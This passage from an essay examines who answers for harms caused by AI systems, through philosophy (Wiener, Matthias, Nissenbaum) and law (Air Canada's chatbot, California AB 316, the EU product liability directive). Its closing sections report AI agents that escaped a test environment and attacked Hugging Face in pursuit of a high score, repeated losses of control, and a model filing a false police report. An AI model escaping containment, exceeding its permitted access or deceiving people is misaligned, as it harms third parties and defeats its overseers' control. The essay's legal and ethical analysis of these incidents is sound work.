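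In the same year, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed tools for linking an agent's actions to the people behind it, such as identifiers that other programs could check, and ways to undo what it had done. These tools would help with the problem of many hands, though knowing whose agent did something does not settle whether that person was at fault. Stephen Casper and colleagues surveyed 67 agents and found that developers had published a formal safety policy for only about a fifth of them. An operator is poorly placed to accept a risk that nobody has described to him, which is a reason to blame the developer more.

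### A program that drifts after sale

Suppose the skin-cancer program keeps learning after a hospital buys it. The hospital removes and tests only the moles that the program flags. In the first year, the program catches 95 of 100 cancers. The hospital records the other five as harmless moles, and the program learns from those records to pass similar ones. Two years later, it catches only 80 of 100. The records still show no missed cancers, because the hospital never tested the moles that the program passed. Then a patient dies of a cancer that the program would have flagged on the day the hospital bought it.

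| Position | Who answers for the death |
|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody, though the company may answer for the sale if it hid the risk |
| Sparrow, if his argument about war applies here | The hospital, unless the program really chooses, in which case nobody does |
| Wiener | The managers who relied on a program they knew they did not understand |
| Blame for the release | The company, for selling a program that could drift unnoticed |
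| Champagne and Tonkens | Whoever agreed in advance to answer for it |
| Nissenbaum | Everyone whose fault contributed, once investigators find them |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | Perhaps nobody is to blame, but the doctor and the hospital owe explanations, and somebody should have had the job of checking |
| Tigard | The company and the hospital must explain, and someone must correct the program |
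| Königs | Anyone who says "nobody" must show why, and why it matters |
| Danaher | The gap is not welcome, because missing a cancer is not a tragic choice |

Matthias is right that nobody could have predicted which patients the program would fail, but the company could have detected the decline without knowing that. It could have tested every update on the same 1,000 old cases, 100 of them cancerous, and kept those cases out of the program's training. The number of cancers found would have fallen from about 95 to about 80, and the hospital could have gone back to an earlier version. A company that provided no such test, or a hospital that had one and did not run it, would be at fault in the ordinary way.

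Now suppose that they ran the test every month, and the program still learned to ignore a rare cancer that was missing from the old cases. If no careful person would have thought to include it, nobody is to blame, as Matthias says. But the loss of the Mars vehicle was the same kind of accident. Such accidents happened before learning machines, though learning machines may make them more frequent. Even a program that never learns can get worse in ways its designer did not foresee if the hospital's patients change.

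### Did the later authors read Wiener?

Terrell Bynum says in *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (2000) that Wiener founded the field during the Second World War, while working on an anti-aircraft gun. Bynum's *Milestones in the History of Information and Computer Ethics* also begins with Wiener's founding of information ethics. The wartime date is too early even by Bynum's own account, since he says in *Norbert Wiener's Vision* that Wiener began to write and lecture about these ethical questions soon after the war.

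"Founder" can mean the first person to treat a subject seriously, or the person from whom others learned it. Wiener has a strong claim to be the first. The evidence that others learned it from him is much thinner. *Milestones* has a separate heading for the years "after Wiener and before Maner", meaning Walter Maner, who gave computer ethics its name in the 1970s. *The History of Digital Ethics* says that when data processing became common, ethicists turned to privacy, data security and the power that comes with access to information, none of which is central to *God and Golem, Inc.*

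Wiener's profession did not help spread his ideas. For several years, Heims asked mathematicians and scientists what they thought of Wiener's social concerns. According to Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery*, the typical answer was that he was a great mathematician but an eccentric.

Neither Matthias's reference list nor Sparrow's notes mention Wiener. For his account of responsibility, Matthias relies on philosophers such as P. F. Strawson, Fischer and Ravizza. Sparrow's notes don't mention Matthias either, although Sparrow had published an article in the same journal in the same year as Matthias. *Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* names the two as the main defenders of the gap, and they seem to have reached it separately. This makes it easier to believe that they also reached it without Wiener. Anyone who thinks that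 blame requires foresight, and then considers a machine that learns, is likely to run into the problem.

Nissenbaum does not list Wiener among the references in her 1996 article. She took her account of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, and the problem of many hands from the political theorist Dennis Thompson. Some of Wiener's thinking may have reached her through Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, but the references are not enough to prove it. She cites a 1972 article by Weizenbaum, who in a later book quoted Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that people understand too late. Wiener's ideas resemble those of these authors, but present evidence does not show that he influenced them. His influence is easier to document in the debate about giving goals to machines, where Stuart Russell quotes him directly.

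### What Wiener did not consider

Samuel designed the checkers program, operated it and lost to it, so there was little doubt about who should answer for it. Wiener mostly discusses blame in similarly small cases, such as a master and his slave or an official and his button. He described armies and corporations as machines made of people, but he did not work out how to divide the blame among those people. He also did not have to consider a hospital program built on another company's model and trained on a third company's data. If he asked who had knowingly handed over the decision in that case, each party could honestly say it had handed over only part of it.

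Wiener also did not say to whom the official should answer. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who holds that accountability requires a person to explain himself to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a newspaper, which may impose a penalty. Wiener's official has only his conscience to satisfy, and there might be no one else left to question him after the last atomic war.

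Wiener never distinguished blame from the duty to compensate, although he had a good example of the difference in "The Monkey's Paw". In the story, the factory offers the parents money without admitting responsibility, but Wiener did not comment on the offer.

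## Can a company defend itself in court by blaming its machine?

A lawyer would find nothing odd in the factory's offer, because a company can owe money for a death without deserving blame for it. Whether a blameless company owes money depends largely on which of two legal rules applies.

Under negligence law, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, and nobody can guard against a danger they could not have foreseen. California's Civil Code, as quoted by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee, makes everyone pay for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". But it can be enough that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. In a case the British House of Lords decided in 1963, Post Office workers had left a manhole in Edinburgh open with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while an eight-year-old boy was playing there, and an explosion burned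 him badly. The Post Office had to pay because anyone could have expected a lamp to burn a child, even though nobody could have expected the explosion. A court that reasoned this way about a learning machine would not require its designer to have predicted exactly what the machine did.

Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes, even if the maker was careful. California's Supreme Court adopted this rule in the same year, after a piece of wood flew out of William Greenman's power tool and hit him on the forehead. Justice Roger Traynor reasoned that manufacturers should bear such costs because the people they injure cannot protect themselves. The victim still has to prove a defect, so a case about a learning machine would depend on how safe the machine should have been. Both rulings came months before Wiener signed his preface, but he does not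 discuss either.

### Air Canada's chatbot

After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction afterward. The airline's policy did not allow this, so Air Canada refused him the money, and he took the airline to British Columbia's online small claims tribunal.

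The tribunal ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that the airline owed him a duty of care and had negligently given him misleading information, and that he had relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", according to the ruling as quoted in Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It called that "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

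The case is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Lenczner Slaght (2024), another law firm, points out that the "separate legal entity" was the tribunal's reading of what the airline meant. An employee represented the airline, and apparently nobody gave evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had designed it. Other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal's decision. The correct policy was elsewhere on the same website, which made the mistake easy to find, so the tribunal did not have to consider harm that nobody could have foreseen.

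The airline's comparison with servants would not have helped it anyway, because employers are normally responsible for what their employees tell customers at work. Wiener similarly argues that people remain responsible for what they delegate to machines.

### California's ban on one defense

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill passed its final Assembly vote 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*, and took effect on 1 January 2026. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), its sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, cited cases of AI coaxing children into self-harm or suicide.

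The first version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) did not mention people who modify AI or list any defenses that would remain. The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, lets defendants present any other affirmative defense, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity was also at fault.

A company can therefore no longer defend itself in a California court by blaming its machine, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the machine would do. The legislature has in effect sided with Samuel, who traced a machine's behavior to its programmer. It left Wiener's concern, whether people can foresee what a machine will do, for the courts to decide case by case. Matthias's responsibility gap could come up again in those cases as an argument about foreseeability.

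Defendants can still blame each other. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33 percent of the fault for a fatal crash to Tesla, whose Autopilot system was steering, and the rest to the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone. Tesla therefore owed about $43 million of the $129 million in compensatory damages, plus $200 million in punitive damages. That case did not fall under California law, but it shows how juries divide fault. In California, each negligent defendant pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If a jury could assign 40 percent of the fault to the software, the victim could not collect that share of those damages from anyone.

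The law firm Baker Botts calls California's ban on this defense "narrow but targeted" and connects it with a 1979 IBM remark that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. California accepts that computers can't be held accountable, but it still allows companies to let them make such decisions, as long as the companies answer for the results.

### Software as a defective product in Europe

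The European Union has extended strict liability for defective products to software. The rules date from 1985 and were last revised in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised law, Directive 2024/2853, treats software, including AI, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect.

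In judging this, courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm that behavior causes.

The maker of the skin-cancer program that drifted after a hospital bought it would have trouble defending itself under these rules. Makers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes that defense when the defect comes from software, its updates or a missing safety update, as long as these are within the maker's control.

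A maker can still escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The EU's Court of Justice held in 1997, under the old directive, that this knowledge means the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the company itself knew. Finland and Luxembourg denied makers this defense under the old rules, and the new rules let states keep such exceptions or add them for particular kinds of product.

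A harder question is whether the general risk must be undiscoverable or only the particular fault. In 2001 the English High Court heard claims from 114 people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known that some blood carried the virus, but for years they had no test to show which bags did. The judge still refused the defense because the risk was known. By the same reasoning, the maker of a learning machine could hardly ever use the defense, since everyone knows that such machines sometimes learn the wrong thing. If a court asked instead whether anyone could have discovered the particular fault, the defense might still cover a machine's failure on a rare cancer that no careful person would have thought to include in the tests.

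| Defense | Negligence in California | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The AI acted on its own | Barred | Does not help |
| We took reasonable care | Allowed | Does not help |
| Nobody could have known | Allowed if the harm was unforeseeable | Allowed if the defect was undiscoverable |
| Another company was also at fault | May reduce the payment | Does not reduce what the victim can claim |

The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to pass laws implementing it. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a country misses the deadline, victims there cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Judges must interpret the country's existing law to fit the directive as far as they can, and a victim who still loses may have a claim against the state.

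The directive also limits claims to death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or personal data. Moffatt could not have used it to recover his fare, nor could a woman use it to recover welfare payments she lost because of a faulty program.

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product rules therefore still depend on each country's law, and a victim may have to find the fault inside a program they cannot inspect.

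### The electronic person

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would themselves be liable for any damage they caused. The resolution opens with a list of imagined creatures that includes Pygmalion's statue, Frankenstein's monster and the golem of Prague.

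A robot could be a legal person without having a mind, just as a company is. If every robot came with an insurance fund, a victim could claim from the fund without finding out which of a dozen suppliers had made the mistake. Rosenfeld had imagined a robot demanding the vote, but the Parliament's proposal would mostly have made robots liable for damages.

Making a robot a legal person could leave its victims short of compensation, because its owner decides how much money it has. If a robot with a fund of €1 million does €5 million of damage, the victims lose €4 million, and the owner keeps whatever the robot earned. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people could use such legal persons to shield themselves from liability. In 2018, more than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics signed an open letter against the proposal. A law could require larger funds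 or make the owner pay the rest, but then the fund or the owner would compensate the victims, and the robot would not need to be a person.

The resolution was more cautious than its reputation suggests. It held that for the time being a human must be responsible, and that the longer a robot's training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be. The Commission never proposed the new status, and in 2020 the Parliament called for the law to make clear that AI systems have no legal personality. US law also denies machines some of the standing people have. *OpenAI agent breach strains IP rules built around human conduct* (Ritti, 2026) notes that AI cannot by itself count as an author or inventor.

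### When liability falls on the wrong party

Strict liability can discourage useful products because a company pays for the harm it does but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a diagnostic program prevents 100 deaths a year and causes 5. If its maker earns €8 million a year from the program and owes €2 million for each death, it loses €2 million a year and may stop selling the program. About 95 more people would then die each year. The maker could raise its price or improve the program, and a court might decide that a program that saves so many more people than it harms is not defective. But a company that cannot predict the ruling may stop selling before a court makes one.

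Lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine drove several American manufacturers out of the market in the 1980s. In 1986 Congress created a fund, later financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. Lawsuits also affected medical implants. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that new implant patents fell sharply after lawsuits frightened companies that supplied plastics for the devices. These suppliers earned very little from implants and had not designed them. A company that offers one general AI model to thousands of developers could be in a similar position, except that it knows far more about its model than the developers do.

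Liability does not always reduce innovation. The economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that American manufacturers facing higher liability costs tended to spend more on research, except where the costs were very high. This finding supports moderate liability, but a legislature would still have to work out what counts as moderate for AI.

Criminal prosecution can also miss some of the people at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They also criticized Uber's safety culture, though they called the safety driver's inattention the probable cause. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks, and prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The safety driver,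 Rafaela Vasquez, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but so were people who had designed a job that consisted mainly of watching a car drive itself.

### California against OpenAI

The most important test of these ideas so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. AI agents running on the models escaped, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over about two and a half days. Nobody had told them to do this. A commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, explains that the task was to get the highest possible score and that the model guessed Hugging Face had the answers.

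The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reported that OpenAI said two of its models "were responsible". The word can mean that the models were to blame or only that they caused the event, as when people say a storm was responsible for a flood. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that companies can be responsible for models that are not fully under their control.

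California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, without the protections it builds into its public products. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack and learned of it only from Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

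The case for foreseeability depends largely on dates. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes an earlier suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). That suit draws on OpenAI's technical report and a separate investigation by the research nonprofit METR. LASST alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and that OpenAI took a compromised tool offline on 5 July, restarted the tests on 7 July, and lost control again within days. If that is right, the agents had already got out once before OpenAI restarted the tests, so it didn't have to predict how they would do it.

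OpenAI's public answer does not blame the machine. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the state seemed to be singling out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. There is evidence that the problem is widespread. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with other nonprofits against five AI companies, also lists a false report that an Anthropic model made to the Philadelphia police.

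This may help OpenAI with the public more than in court. In a well-known American case from 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed the weather warnings and lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm. Few tugs had working radios, but the court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to take precautions. If every lab has identified the danger, it is also harder for any of them to call it unforeseeable. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected behavior by AI as foreseeable evidence of poor safeguards. That would be unfair if the jurors relied on hindsight, so the warnings before July matter a lot.

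The state is suing under California's law against unfair business practices and calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, an interference with rights that the community shares. In a lead paint case, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers had known of the danger when they promoted the paint. If the courts apply that standard here, the state will have to show what OpenAI actually knew, not just what it should have foreseen.

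LASST has a similar difficulty. It invokes AB 316 to stop OpenAI from arguing that the agents acted autonomously, but California's hacking law applies to people who access a computer "knowingly", and removing OpenAI's defense doesn't prove that knowledge. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's claim that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or willful blindness. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". LASST also cites METR's finding that some agents described their own conduct as out of scope and unethical, but it is unsettled whether an agent's "knowledge" counts as the company's. Singapore's highest court decided a simpler case in 2020, after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. It considered what the programmer had known when he wrote his program, which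 made sense because the program followed fixed rules. The programmer of a learning machine may have known nothing relevant when writing it.

On 22 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta repeated his accusation that OpenAI had put growth and speed ahead of safety, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Neither suit has come to trial.

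### Paying without blame

Like Wiener, these rules don't let people escape responsibility by blaming a machine, and the European directive also follows his view that makers are responsible for what a machine does even when its behavior is unpredictable. But the rules mostly don't address the person who makes the decision. Wiener accused an official of cowardice, whereas Air Canada paid Moffatt without anyone having to establish who had put the chatbot on the website or whether that person had checked it. A company can also buy insurance against a claim, which would not have relieved Wiener's official of blame.

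The law is in some ways harsher than Wiener, because a careful manufacturer may have to pay for a defect it had no good reason to suspect. But the law is also more lenient, because a claim for damages normally requires harm. A general who hands a decision about nuclear war to a machine he does not understand has done what Wiener condemned, even if the machine never launches a weapon.

The penalties in California's suit show that the size of a fine can have little to do with the degree of blame. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court might count violations differently, and the state also wants any profits from the alleged violations. But the state is also seeking court orders to change how OpenAI works, and these probably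 matter more than the money because they could prevent another attack.

Some officials want to hold individuals responsible. In its own suit against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for conduct it calls reckless and willful. Several US senators have proposed both criminal and civil liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Criminal liability is closer to Wiener's idea of responsibility because prosecutors usually have to prove what a particular person knew or intended. It could also lead to more cases like Vasquez's, in which only the person in the car was convicted.

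Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wants OpenAI to publish a record of everything the models did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The record would help researchers understand the agents, but it might not show who at OpenAI decided to restart the tests in July or what that person had been told.
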